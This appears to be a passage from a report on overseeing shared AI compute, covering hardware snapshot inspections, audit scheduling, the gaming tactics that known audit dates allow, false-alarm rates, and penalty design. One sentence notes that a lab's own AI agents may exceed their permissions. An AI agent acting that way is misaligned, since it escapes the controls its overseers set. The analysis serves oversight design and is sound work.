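One row of Shavit's table covers a run of 9.9 × 10^24 operations by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Finishing in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would hold at least one after 30 days, so x, the share of the owner's chips holding a snapshot from the run, is about 0.036. For a 90% chance of catching the run, the table gives 771 inspections a year, or about 63 every 30 days, while the exact formula gives about 758 a year. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot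 taken before a run reaches the threshold could equally have come from a permitted run that stopped below it.

The number is small because the run occupies a sizeable share of the chips. For a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, the table gives 24,300 inspections a year. Shavit found that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, since each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. For a world with ten million faster chips, Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find runs of around 10^25 operations. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

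In the running case, the formula shows how much it helps to know where to look. Suppose the diverted work stays on 23 chips and a snapshot would reveal its purpose. To find it with 90% probability, the monitor would need about 10,500 inspections every 30 days if it sampled from a pool of 100,000 chips, but only 11 if it sampled from the company's own 114.

Shavit's system was a proposal, and the logging it depends on does not yet exist. The chips would need firmware (built-in control software) that interrupts them at random moments, copies the weights and records a hash of the copy. The moments must be random because an owner who could predict them could swap in false weights just beforehand. The hardware would also have to reject unapproved or outdated firmware and prove to an outsider which version was running.

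Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that some of this was already available. The H100 accepts only signed firmware at startup and can issue signed reports about its own state. But Ansari classes Shavit's method as still requiring research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Physical inspection is feasible today but labour-intensive.

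A monitor of shared compute often doesn't need the special hardware. Shavit had to assume that the owner of the chips might be cheating, but a monitor that trusts the provider can sample jobs from the scheduler's list.

### Fixed schedules and random audits

Suppose a monitor oversees 100 organisations and can conduct 25 audits a year. Auditing each organisation every fourth year on a published schedule is easy to plan and treats everyone alike. But if each audit covers only the current year, the company in the running case can divert hours for three years and comply in the fourth, gaining $1.2 million every four years without any risk from audits. Field studies of inspections could show whether real firms exploit such gaps.

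The monitor could close much of the gap by auditing past years as well, since the company cannot undo what it has already run. The provider would then have to keep job records and logs for at least four years. A company that knew the schedule would still benefit from the loss of shorter-lived evidence, such as what staff remember about a particular job.

With random audits, every organisation has a 25% chance of an audit each year, so none can rule one out in any year. The monitor has to make a fresh draw from all the organisations every year for this to work. If it instead audited all 100 in random order over four years, any organisation audited in the first year would know it was safe for the next three.

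Simulations in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) show how important it is to keep the draw secret. A simulated company submits 12 reports, one every six months, on a quantity that changes randomly over time. In some rounds, an auditor compares the report with the true value and flags any gap too large to be statistical noise. Burnat and Davidson based the timetable on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms.

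They gave the company five ways to mislead the auditor:

- report figures that are two rounds old;
- add five percentage points to every report;
- choose the most favourable of five estimates;
- add five points while basing the report on 100 cases instead of 1,000;
- add five points only in rounds without an audit.

Burnat and Davidson tested these against five audit policies, running each combination 30 times. Under the first three, the auditor checked a single round, every third round, or four randomly chosen rounds whose dates the company knew. Under the fourth, the auditor checked every third round and rejected any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Under the fifth, the auditor began with two audits and switched to auditing every round after seeing a suspicious gap.

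When the company knew the audit dates and inflated its figures only between them, no policy ever caught it. This follows from the set-up, because the company was honest at every audit. Even the policy that responded to suspicion failed, since its first audits found nothing suspicious. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, the audits caught a company that inflated every report in all 30 runs. They also caught, in every run, a company that guessed the four dates and was honest only then. There are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so a guess is almost certain to get at least one date wrong.

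The company that based its reports on fewer cases was audited but escaped detection under four of the five policies, because it had weakened the evidence. The auditor's margin for noise was about three percentage points with 1,000 cases, small enough to detect a five-point gap, but almost ten points with 100 cases, which was too large. Under the suspicion-based policy, the raw gap raised the number of audits to eight, but all eight applied the same margin and none produced a formal finding. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the company at the first audit, but would also flag an honest organisation that had few cases to report.

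For shared compute, these results suggest that a monitor should publish the audit rate, since organisations must know it to be deterred by it, but keep the dates secret. The monitor should also set a minimum for the records an auditor must receive. The simulations do not show how common such tactics are. Burnat and Davidson chose the size of the false reports so that the tactics would work, gave the auditor perfect knowledge of the true value, and included no gains or penalties. The simulated companies follow fixed plans, so the benchmark does not show which tactic a profit-seeking company would choose.

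### Targeting by risk

A monitor usually has some idea of where misuse is likely. Suppose 20 of the 100 organisations have large allocations of heavily discounted chips, which make misuse more tempting. 30% of these organisations misuse compute, compared with 5% of the other 80. If the monitor draws its 25 audits at random from all 100, it will find two cases a year on average. If it audits all 20 high-risk organisations and draws the other five audits from the rest, it will find five.

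Targeting that finds more cases does not necessarily deter more misuse. For the high-risk group, it raises the annual chance of detection from 20% to 80%, which may be enough to change their behaviour. For the other 80 organisations, it lowers that chance from 20% to 5%. If their misuse rate rose from 5% to 15% as a result, there would be eight more cases of misuse each year, of which the monitor would find only 0.4 on average. Predicting how each group will respond requires a model such as an inspection game, in which the audit rate and the organisations' behaviour depend on each other.

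Organisations may also learn what attracts an audit. If the monitor always audits allocations above 500,000 GPU-hours, a company can apply for 490,000 or split a larger request between two subsidiaries. The monitor can make this less rewarding by raising the audit rate gradually with allocation size instead of sharply at a threshold.

### Targeting by past record

Harrington (1988) showed that a monitor can gain extra leverage by using an organisation's record. Heyes and Rickman summarise the puzzle behind his model in *Regulatory dealing*: firms complied much of the time, even though the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it observed and the expected penalty for those it did pursue was small compared with the cost of compliance.

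In Harrington's model, the monitor divides firms into a lightly audited group and a heavily audited one with larger penalties. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the heavy group, and a firm that passes an audit in the heavy group can move back. By complying, a firm in the heavy group avoids a possible penalty now and may earn lighter treatment later. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that a firm may therefore comply even when this costs more than the expected penalty for the current year.

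The effect can be large. Suppose that the monitor audits 10% of the light group and 50% of the heavy group each year, and that audits find misuse 80% of the time. The penalty is $450,000 in the heavy group and nothing in the light group, and the company values money a year from now at 90% of money today. Friesen's formula, with allowance for audits that miss misuse, then gives the following for the company in the running case:

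- The chance of being caught in the heavy group is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the expected penalty for a year of misuse there is $180,000.
- A complying company leaves the heavy group with probability 0.5 a year. A misusing company leaves only if an audit misses the misuse, with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
- A misusing company in the light group stays there with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Being in the light group is therefore worth $180,000 ÷ [1 − 0.9 × (0.92 − 0.1)], or about $687,000 in avoided penalties over time.
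- Compliance raises the chance of leaving by 0.4, which is worth 0.9 × 0.4 × $687,000, or about $247,000.

The two benefits total about $427,000, which exceeds the $400,000 gain from misuse, so the company complies while it is in the heavy group. Ordinary audits with the same penalty could not make it comply, because even if the monitor audited everyone every year, the expected penalty would be only 0.8 × $450,000 = $360,000.

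But the company still misuses compute whenever it is in the light group, where there is no penalty. In the long run, it is in the heavy group, and therefore complies, only about 14% of the time. Friesen shows that the scheme offers no advantage if the monitor wants full compliance. A company that always complies never moves from the light group to the heavy one, so the threat of harsher treatment there does not affect it. The penalties in the light group would have to be enough to ensure compliance on their own.

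Friesen also proposes a version for monitors who accept partial compliance. The monitor does not audit the light group. It moves firms into the heavy group at random and lets them out only after they pass an audit. This takes fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme but cannot achieve high compliance rates or deter firms with a lot to gain. Both versions assume that the monitor knows what compliance costs each firm.

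Harrington's model is one possible explanation for why firms complied despite few penalties. Heyes and Rickman suggest that the agency may instead have tolerated violations in some settings in return for greater compliance in others. High compliance with few penalties is therefore weak evidence that moving firms between groups works in practice.

On shared compute, an organisation might escape a bad record by applying through a new company, unless the monitor tracks ownership. False alarms also matter more, because they can put an honest organisation in the heavily audited group. At an audit rate of 50% a year, it would wait two years on average for the audit that could clear it.

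### Why some audits should stay random

A monitor that audits only suspects learns nothing from its audits about everyone else. If it believes that small research groups never misuse compute and so never audits them, its audit records will show no misuse by them even if it occurs. Random audits can reveal that the belief is wrong. They also keep the chance of detection above zero for organisations that look safe. Honest organisations may accept an audit more readily if being selected does not mean they are under suspicion.

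The random share of audits has to be large enough to indicate how common misuse is. In the example with 80 lower-risk organisations, five random audits a year would have an 18% chance of finding at least one case of misuse if the misuse rate were 5%, and a 47% chance if it were 15%. A year without findings would therefore be weak evidence about which rate was correct. Over three years, the chances would rise to 46% and 85%, so three years without findings would be fairly strong evidence against the higher rate.

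## What to do with an alarm

When nearly everyone complies, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than real ones.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose users run 10,000 jobs on a cluster that permits only inference, and 1% of the jobs are unauthorised training. The monitor uses the telemetry classifier built by Rahman and Tajdari, which caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates, it would flag about 99 of the 100 unauthorised jobs and 303 of the 9,900 permitted ones. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about a quarter, would point to unauthorised training. This is only an illustration, because the published rates apply to 30-second windows of readings, not whole jobs.

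In their own tests, Rahman and Tajdari found that 97.4% of the runs the classifier flagged as training were in fact training. The figure is so high partly because most of the test runs were training. Operators cannot expect the same figure on a cluster where misuse is rare.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = odds of misuse before the alarm × (t ÷ u)

Here t is the chance that the detector flags an unauthorised job, and u is the chance that it flags a permitted one. In the example, the odds before the alarm are 1 to 99 and t ÷ u is about 32, so the odds afterwards are about 32 to 99. This again means that about a quarter of alarms are real. If 10% of jobs were unauthorised, 78% of alarms would be real, and if only 0.1% of jobs were unauthorised, 3% of alarms would be.

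Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to systems that detect computer break-ins and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in their usefulness. For a substantial share of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate might have to be about one in 100,000, which Axelsson thought may be unattainable. The requirement is so strict because break-ins are a tiny share of the events in a computer's logs. By contrast, if 1% of jobs were misuse, about half the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

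### Adding a second check

Suppose the monitor examines the 402 flagged jobs with a current probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp tested, and that the probe catches 97% of training and wrongly flags 3% of other work. (They reported 97% overall accuracy across three types of work, so these two rates are assumptions.) If the two checks err independently, the probe will confirm about 96 of the 99 real alarms and only nine of the 303 false ones. The share of alarms that are real rises from 25% to 91%, but the monitor misses three more unauthorised jobs.

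The two checks are unlikely to be fully independent. Both respond to how much power the chip draws, so if one misclassifies a scientific simulation as training, the other may too. If the probe wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, only 39% of the confirmed alarms would be real. The monitor needs a different kind of evidence, such as the job's code or the user's explanation, to clear honest work that resembles training.

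### Setting the threshold

How sure the monitor should be before acting depends on the costs of the two errors. Let W be the cost of acting against an honest organisation, and let M be the harm that the action would prevent if the misuse is real. If r is the probability that the alarm is real, acting is worthwhile when rM is greater than (1 − r)W, which means

r > W ÷ (W + M).

In the running case, suppose the monitor is considering suspending the company for a month while it investigates. If the company is diverting hours, the suspension saves about $33,000 in misused subsidy. If the company is innocent, it has to replace about 83,000 GPU-hours on the open market at an extra $2 each, or $167,000 in total. The monitor should therefore suspend only if it is at least 83% sure that the company is diverting hours. This calculation leaves out the approved work that a guilty company would also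 lose, which a monitor may or may not care about.

Asking the company a question is much cheaper than suspension. If answering takes $2,000 of its staff time, and the question would be enough to stop any misuse, asking is justified when the alarm has more than about a 6% chance of being real. A 25% chance would justify a question but not a suspension. For a regulator who feared $10 million of harm from a dangerous training run, the threshold for suspension would be below 2%.

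The monitor can use the same costs to set the detector's sensitivity. If 1% of jobs are misuse, the readings must be about 495 times as likely under misuse as under honest use to justify suspending the company, but only six times as likely to justify a query. The telemetry classifier's ratio of 32 is enough for a query, and two independent checks of similar quality would give a ratio of about 1,000. But these ratios are averages over all flagged jobs. Readings that barely trigger the alarm are weaker evidence, and the monitor should set the threshold with them in mind.

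It should also measure false alarms on data that it did not use to choose the threshold. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to catch training that a developer had hidden among long stretches of inference. They chose the lowest threshold that added no false alarms on their recordings of ordinary work. For a classifier not trained on this disguise, the rule raised detection from between 48% and 88% to at least 98%. When they instead chose the threshold on one part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, the rule added some false alarms.

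A monitor can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when offenders are rare, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. In the running case, if the company were guilty, waiting a week would let it gain about $7,700 more. That is a small amount to risk to avoid a wrongful suspension, though waiting would make less sense if the unauthorised use could cause severe or irreversible harm.

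### Why both kinds of error weaken deterrence

Missed breaches weaken deterrence by making misuse less risky. The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that wrongful penalties weaken it too, because they reduce the benefit of complying. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their economics dictionary entry, *law, public enforcement of*, that deterrence depends on how much breaking the rule adds to the expected penalty.

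Let p be the annual chance that a misusing organisation is penalised, and let e be the same chance for an honest one. With a penalty of F, misuse costs pF on average and compliance costs eF. An organisation that cares only about its average financial result will comply if

(p − e)F ≥ G.

If the monitor in the running case combines audits with a traffic review and penalises every organisation that either check flags, p is 0.44 and e is about 0.06. With an illustrative penalty of $1 million, the expected penalty is $440,000 for misuse and about $60,000 for compliance. Misuse still pays, even though its expected penalty exceeds the $400,000 gain, because an organisation that misuses compute expects to lose only about $380,000 more in penalties than one that complies.

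Now suppose the monitor investigates each alarm before imposing a penalty. A few guilty companies persuade the monitor not to penalise them, so p falls to 0.42, but e falls to 0.005. The difference rises to $415,000, and the company complies. Investigating first strengthens deterrence in this case, even though more offenders go unpunished.

In this model, a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that a guilty person escapes punishment weakens deterrence as much as the same rise in the chance that an innocent person is punished. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) tested this prediction on 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to take €10 from another, knowing the chances that a thief would escape a €10 fine and that an honest student would be fined the same amount. Among the 48 students in the first experiment, 29.2% stole when there were no errors.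 The share rose to 81.3% when thieves had a 50% chance of escaping the fine, and to 86.5% when honest students had a 50% chance of being fined.

In a second experiment, in which 144 students each decided once, the corresponding shares were 75.0% and 91.7%. Wrongful fines did more damage than missed thefts, but this was because of how much the students had to lose. A wrongful fine took an honest student's entire €10, whereas a thief who paid the fine still had €10 left. When Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to make the stakes comparable, the difference disappeared. A startup that could not survive a wrongful penalty may react similarly, while a large company may behave more as Png's model predicts.

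The experiments support the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size on shared compute. Their error rates were far higher than a provider would tolerate. The fine also equalled the sum stolen, so theft broke even on average without errors, and any errors made it profitable.

Png's result also depends on the type of mistake. Rizzolli and Stanca discuss an objection by Henrik Lando, who argued that wrongful penalties do not weaken deterrence when the authority knows that an offence took place but blames the wrong person. An organisation may risk being blamed for someone else's offence whether or not it commits any itself. On shared compute, this could happen if one project charged its jobs to another's account. But a false alarm usually means that the monitor has flagged permitted work as misuse, and Png's result applies to that kind of mistake.

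Wrongful penalties can also drive honest users away. If an honest organisation has a 6% risk each year of wrongly receiving a fixed penalty of $1 million, its expected loss is $60,000 a year. The company in the running case would accept that for a subsidy worth $2 million, but a research group with 5,000 GPU-hours, whose subsidy is worth $10,000, would do better not to apply.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

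An alarm may come from a broken sensor, a job logged under the wrong project, or a project that has drifted from its approved purpose. A company that is diverting compute hours could also offer any of these explanations.

If the monitor accepts such explanations too readily, deterrence fails. Suppose it finds misuse with probability 0.44, but the company can pass off 60% of the findings as faults. The chance of a penalty falls to about 0.18, and the expected value of a $1 million penalty falls to $176,000. Better detectors would not solve this problem, because the monitor has already found the misuse but cannot prove that it wasn't a fault. The problem also arises when a lab's own AI agents exceed their permissions without the lab intending it.

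Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous findings under an international agreement. The monitor first asks for clarification, then investigates the suspicious facility or activity more closely, for example by sampling more of its work. If doubts remain, it can use more intrusive checks, such as having people inspect the records directly. In extreme cases, it can demand a pause in computing while it investigates. Closer investigation also burdens the organisation under investigation, which gives honest users a reason to keep their declarations accurate.

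They also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or imposing it with some probability, so that nobody can commit a large violation through a series of ambiguous small ones. On shared compute, a monitor could base the penalty on an organisation's record. If honest organisations have a 5% chance of an unexplained anomaly each month, and the months are independent, only about 0.2% will have four or more in a year, so four anomalies would be much stronger evidence than one. But a single faulty sensor can produce an anomaly every month, so the monitor should rule out a common cause before treating the anomalies as separate evidence.

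### Strict responsibility or a duty to explain

A monitor could stop organisations from using malfunctions as an excuse by holding them strictly responsible for every anomaly they cannot explain. Polinsky and Shavell contrast strict liability, which applies whenever harm occurs, with fault-based liability, which applies only to behaviour that falls below a standard. Strict liability is easier to administer because the authority does not have to set a standard or judge whether anyone met it. Under fault-based liability, people who behave responsibly need not fear a penalty, provided the authority judges them correctly.

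Strict responsibility is a poor fit for shared compute because the provider controls most of the equipment. A customer cannot prevent a fault in the provider's power meter and may be unable to prove that it happened. Penalising the customer for such a fault would raise e in the deterrence condition and discourage honest users from applying.

A customer can control whether it meets a duty to explain and keep records. It would have to log what each large job was for, keep the code and customer details, and produce them on request. It would not have to prove the cause of a fault in someone else's hardware. The dates on the records would also help the monitor tell a changed project from an invented excuse, since a request to change the project's scope is more convincing if the customer sent it before the alarm.

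The penalty for missing records has to be close to the penalty for misuse. If the fine were $1 million for misuse but only $50,000 for missing logs, a guilty company would have a reason to delete its logs. If penalties are too high, however, organisations may take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly found at fault, a risk that Polinsky and Shavell also note. A three-person research group should not need a compliance officer, so the duty to keep records could apply only to large jobs.

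Providers also have to keep their own records long enough. Discoverer's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2026) warns that operators may delete records of individual jobs six months after a project expires. A user who has to answer an alarm after that might be unable to get the evidence that would clear them.

### From a query to a referral

The terms of four research computing services show which responses are already available. These documents are the *General Terms of Use* (2026) of NAISS, Sweden's national academic computing service; the *General Terms of Use* (2026) of LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland; Discoverer's policy; and the July 2025 terms of Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York State.

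| Terms | Responses to a breach | Notice before suspension | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAISS | From a reprimand to permanent withdrawal of access | None required | Administrative court in Linköping |
| LUMI | Suspension, termination, and liability for damage and costs | None required | District court in Helsinki |
| Discoverer | Warning, cancelled jobs, smaller allocation, suspension, loss of access | No general rule; "where practicable" before deleting or locking data | Under the procedures of the relevant call or contract |
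| Empire AI | Suspension or termination | None required | None stated |

**Query.** None of the terms requires the provider to ask for an explanation before suspending a user. Discoverer can issue a written warning, while NAISS reprimands users it has already found in breach. A useful query would name the suspicious jobs, ask for specific records and set a deadline.

**Throttling** slows a user down, which limits the harm while most of the work continues. In the running case, the monitor could withdraw 23 of the company's 114 chips. An innocent company would lose about $33,000 a month, as much as the funder would save if the company were guilty, so the threshold would be 50% instead of 83%. Discoverer can reduce a user's allocation or scheduling entitlement as a sanction. NAISS and Empire AI already have ways to throttle users, though neither uses them to punish misuse. NAISS lowers the queue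 priority of projects that have exceeded their monthly quota, and Empire AI moves users who have exhausted their allocation to low-priority queues.

**Suspension.** Both NAISS and LUMI can suspend or terminate an account without notice if they have a "justified reason to suspect" a breach, a phrase that neither defines. Yet both promise at least a month's notice before taking away a project's unused hours. Acting without notice makes sense when an intruder may have taken over an account. It is harder to defend when a project is suspected of using its hours for an unapproved purpose, because waiting a week would do little harm.

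**Exclusion.** A ban affects an organisation's future work, so it should require firmer evidence than a temporary suspension. Discoverer records confirmed misuse and may take it into account when the same lead researcher or group applies again. NAISS considers the type of breach and any previous offences when deciding how severe a sanction should be.

**Referral.** NAISS commits to reporting all suspected illegal activity, including breaches of export controls, to the authorities, and informs a user's host organisation of other breaches where relevant. Empire AI may notify the lead researcher, the institution or law enforcement as it sees fit. Telling a university about an unconfirmed alarm can damage a researcher's career, so a provider should normally investigate first unless the law requires an immediate report.

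The terms set no standard of evidence for each step, no maximum length for a suspension and no deadline for the provider's decision. This discretion lets a provider treat a first honest overrun more gently than repeated misuse, but it makes the consequences hard for users to predict. An appeal to a court may come too late to help a project whose allocation lasts only a year.

The provider also bears little of the cost of its mistakes. NAISS and LUMI both disclaim liability for users' losses. In the running case, a wrongful suspension costs the company $167,000, and a provider that considered only its own costs would ignore most of that and suspend too readily. Restoring the lost hours and extending the project's deadline would repair much of the damage. It would also strengthen deterrence by reducing the expected cost of complying.

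## How large the penalty must be

A penalty deters misuse only if the organisation expects to lose more from it than it gains by breaking the rules. In the running case, audits alone have a 0.2 probability of catching the company each year. A $1 million penalty would therefore cost it $200,000 on average, half of what it gains by diverting the hours. To deter the company, the monitor can audit more or raise the penalty.

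### Becker's condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an ordinary economic choice. People offend if they expect to do better than they would by using their time and money in other ways. An offender who escapes keeps the whole gain, G, while one who pays the penalty, F, keeps G − F. If the chance of paying is p, the average result is

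(1 − p)G + p(G − F) = G − pF.

A risk-neutral organisation, which cares only about this average, has nothing to gain from misuse when

pF ≥ G.

The penalty must therefore be at least G ÷ p. In the running case this is $400,000 ÷ 0.2 = $2 million. This is the total the company must lose, so if it has to repay the $400,000 gain, the fine on top of that must be at least $1.6 million.

Dividing the gain by p makes up for the years in which the diversion goes undetected. A company that diverts hours every year until the monitor detects it will, on average, do so for five years and gain $2 million. A monitor with complete records could recover the same amount by reclaiming the gain for every past year, but some providers delete job records within months of a project's end.

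Becker's p is the chance that an offender pays the penalty, which is lower than the chance of detection if some offenders who are caught can talk their way out of it. The table shows the penalty needed to deter an offender from seeking the same $400,000 gain under several conditions from earlier examples.

| Conditions | Chance of paying in a year | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and an independent traffic review | 44% | $0.9 million |
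| Audits alone | 20% | $2 million |
| Audits alone, with 60% of findings passed off as faults | 8% | $5 million |
| Misuse through a related company that is rarely checked | 5% | $8 million |

These figures assume that honest organisations never pay the penalty. If 1% of them paid it each year, the penalty needed with audits alone would rise from $2 million to about $2.1 million.

The penalty needed also depends on attitudes to risk. Shavell (2003) explains in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that a 20% chance of losing $1,000 deters a risk-averse person more than a 40% chance of losing $500, although both cost $200 on average. A cautious company might therefore comply at a penalty below $2 million. A startup that will fail without a new contract may be willing to gamble. Becker shows that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than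 to a proportionate increase in its size.

Audits use staff time, whereas a fine mostly transfers money. For risk-neutral offenders, Becker's model therefore favours very rare audits backed by enormous fines. That policy would be hard to apply to shared compute, partly because the monitor has to know G.

### Estimating the gain

The $400,000 in the running case reflects only the gap between the subsidised and market prices. The full gain is what the company earns through misuse minus what it would earn from its best lawful alternative. The two figures are equal if the company could immediately rent the same chips on the open market.

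Suppose instead that the commercial work is for a client who needs it within a month, and that no provider can supply the chips for two months. The contract would leave the company $1.1 million after all costs except computing. If the company diverts hours, it pays $200,000 for computing and keeps $900,000, whereas if it obeys the rules, it loses the client and earns nothing. G is now $900,000, of which $400,000 comes from cheaper chips and $500,000 from having them in time. The penalty would have to be $4.5 million. A monitor that considered only prices would set it at $2 million, and the company would still expect to gain $500,000 by diverting hours.

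Secrecy can add to the gain. Hiding work inside an approved project avoids the invoices that renting chips elsewhere would create, and no second provider learns about the work. This might be valuable to a company that wants to conceal a product from its rivals or a training run from a regulator. The monitor could estimate the value of secrecy from how much extra companies pay for private machines. Competitive advantage is harder to estimate, because winning one client may bring in others. The monitor also has to avoid counting the same profit both as the value of speed and as competitive advantage.

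If the work is illegal everywhere, the market price of computing is a poor guide to the gain. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models actors who weigh the value of a dangerous AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. If a capability is worth $5 million to a company that cannot get it lawfully, and building it takes 200,000 subsidised hours, G is $4.8 million and the penalty must be $24 million. Sytsma expects the cost of reproducing a capability to fall as hardware and algorithms improve, which would raise G even if the capability became no more valuable.

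When a penalty is meant only to cancel the offender's gain, even a small underestimate of that gain can leave a very harmful act profitable. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, give the example of an act that earns the offender $1,000. If the authority estimates the gain at $950 and fines the offender that amount, the offender still profits by $50, whether the act does $2,000 of harm or $200,000.

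They recommend basing penalties on harm instead. Their numerical example has a million people whose possible gains and harms each range from $1 to $100, and an authority that catches everyone but can misjudge both amounts by up to $1. Penalties based on gain lose 32% of the social benefit that error-free penalties would achieve, while penalties based on harm lose less than 1%. When the authority can misjudge harm by up to $25, harm-based penalties still lose only 4%.

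This approach works best when the harm is much larger than the gain. If a regulator expects a forbidden training run to do $10 million of harm, a penalty of $10 million ÷ 0.2 = $50 million leaves plenty of room for error in estimating the gain, G. The approach does not help with the urgent client, where the funder loses $400,000 in misspent subsidy, less than half of the company's gain. A penalty based on that loss would be $400,000 ÷ 0.2 = $2 million, the same inadequate amount as before.

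### Charging for overuse and forbidding misuse

The $2 million penalty would cost an average of $400,000 a year, which would compensate the funder for its loss but not stop the misuse. Whether that is good enough depends on what the funder wants. In his 1984 article *Prices and Sanctions*, summarised in Cato Institute's *Planning Their Way to Poverty*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter defines a price as money exacted for doing what is permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing what is forbidden. A price should reflect the harm done and leave the choice to the user, whereas a sanction should deter even users who would profit from the forbidden act.

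For some overuse of shared compute, the provider only needs to charge for the extra hours. If a project approved for 1,000,000 GPU-hours needs 1,050,000 and the cluster has spare capacity, the provider can charge the market rate of $3 for each extra hour. On a full cluster, the charge should also cover the cost of delaying other projects. The project's reasons for running over don't matter, because the payment covers the harm.

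In the running case, the funder could sell permission for the diverted hours. If the company declared its commercial work and paid $3 an hour for it, the subsidy would no longer give it a reason to cheat. But a company can avoid the price by hiding the work, so the funder also needs a penalty for undeclared use. With p at 0.2, a fine of $10 for each undeclared hour adds $2 to the expected cost of that hour, which makes hiding the work as expensive as declaring it. A slightly higher fine would make declaring it cheaper.

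A penalty should not act as a price for running a training run that a safety rule bans, or for giving access to a user whom the law excludes, because the authority doesn't want anyone to buy permission. Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, argues that a penalty should take more than the offender gained if the act is forbidden, but should compensate the victim if the act is permitted.

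Cooter's 1984 article also recommends that authorities set a price when they can measure the harm but do not know how much of an activity is best, and use a sanction when they know what behaviour they want but cannot measure the harm in each case. A funder can work out the cost of an extra GPU-hour fairly easily, but a regulator cannot easily calculate the harm from one dangerous model.

With a sanction, the penalty jumps as soon as someone exceeds the limit on permitted use. The jump is large enough that most people stay well within the limit, so a moderate change in the penalty has little effect on them, while moving the limit affects many. The monitor should therefore define the limit carefully. A rule that allows commercial work up to 20% of "total activity", without specifying whose activity counts, would be poor however large the fine.

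### Where high fines stop working

A company cannot lose more than it has, so a fine above that amount adds no deterrence. If the company in the running case can lose only $1 million, the probability of detection must be p = $400,000 ÷ $1 million = 0.4. With audits that find misuse 80% of the time, the monitor would have to audit half of all organisations each year instead of a quarter. The problem is worse if the company can apply through a subsidiary with almost no assets, so a provider might require the parent company to guarantee any penalty.

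Shavell notes that an authority can reduce this problem by penalising a dangerous act before it does any harm. If an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, an authority that always catches the offender can charge $100 for the act itself, which the offender is more likely to be able to pay than $1,000 after an accident. But the authority then has to estimate the risk rather than observe the damage.

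A flat fine provides no marginal deterrence, which is economists' term for the incentive to commit a smaller offence instead of a larger one. Stigler (1974) observes in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. The table compares a flat fine of $2 million with a fine of $10 for each diverted hour, with p at 0.2 throughout.

| Hours diverted | Gain | Expected cost of a flat $2 million fine | Expected cost of a $10 hourly fine |
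|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| 200,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 500,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 |

The flat fine is four times as high as it needs to be for the smallest breach, yet it leaves the company $600,000 better off after the largest. The hourly fine rises as fast as the gain. If larger diversions are easier to detect, the hourly rate can be lower for them.

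Limited assets can undo this too. If the penalty is $10 per diverted hour, a company that can lose only $1 million reaches that limit at 100,000 hours, and further hours add nothing to its penalty. Beyond that point, larger breaches need a higher chance of detection to deter them. The chance must reach 40% for 200,000 hours, and even certain detection would only cancel the gain from diverting 500,000. This is a reason to audit large allocations more heavily, especially those held by companies with few assets.

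Penalties designed for deliberate misuse can also be far too harsh for mistakes. Suppose an employee submits jobs under the wrong project label on a Friday evening, and the jobs occupy all 114 of the company's chips for 60 hours. At $10 per GPU-hour, the company would owe $68,400 for those 6,840 GPU-hours, although the subsidy on them was worth only $13,680.

The $10 rate is too high for mistakes because it assumes that four out of five breaches go undetected. A mistake the company has not tried to hide will usually show up in the logs, so charging $2 an hour recovers the subsidy and leaves no gain. Cooter (1999) similarly concludes that having to pay compensation gives people enough reason to guard against lapses, but that deliberate wrongdoing requires an additional penalty because it may go undetected.

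Cooter also suggests calculating the smallest penalty that makes a precaution worth taking by dividing the precaution's cost by the reduction in risk. If software that checks project labels costs $1,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of a mix-up by ten percentage points, a charge of $10,000 is enough. The $13,680 charge would therefore give the company a reason to buy the software.

A monitor can look for concealment, such as false job descriptions or deleted logs, as evidence of intent, which it cannot observe directly. It could charge $2 an hour for breaches that were visible in accurate records and at least $10 an hour for hidden ones. Stigler also suggests considering the offender's history, since a first offence may be almost accidental and each further one gives more evidence of how likely the offender is to reoffend.

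### Fines, deposits, bans and publicity

A fine is only one way to impose a loss. The next table compares the main alternatives in the running case, with p = 0.2.

| Penalty | Loss if the monitor finds the misuse | Average loss in a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of the gain | $400,000 | $80,000 | Leaves the company ahead on average |
| Fine | $2 million | $400,000 | The company may be unable to pay |
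| Forfeited deposit | $2 million | $400,000 | Ties up honest companies' money |
| One-year ban | $2 million in lost subsidy | $400,000 | Harmless to a company that no longer needs the cluster |
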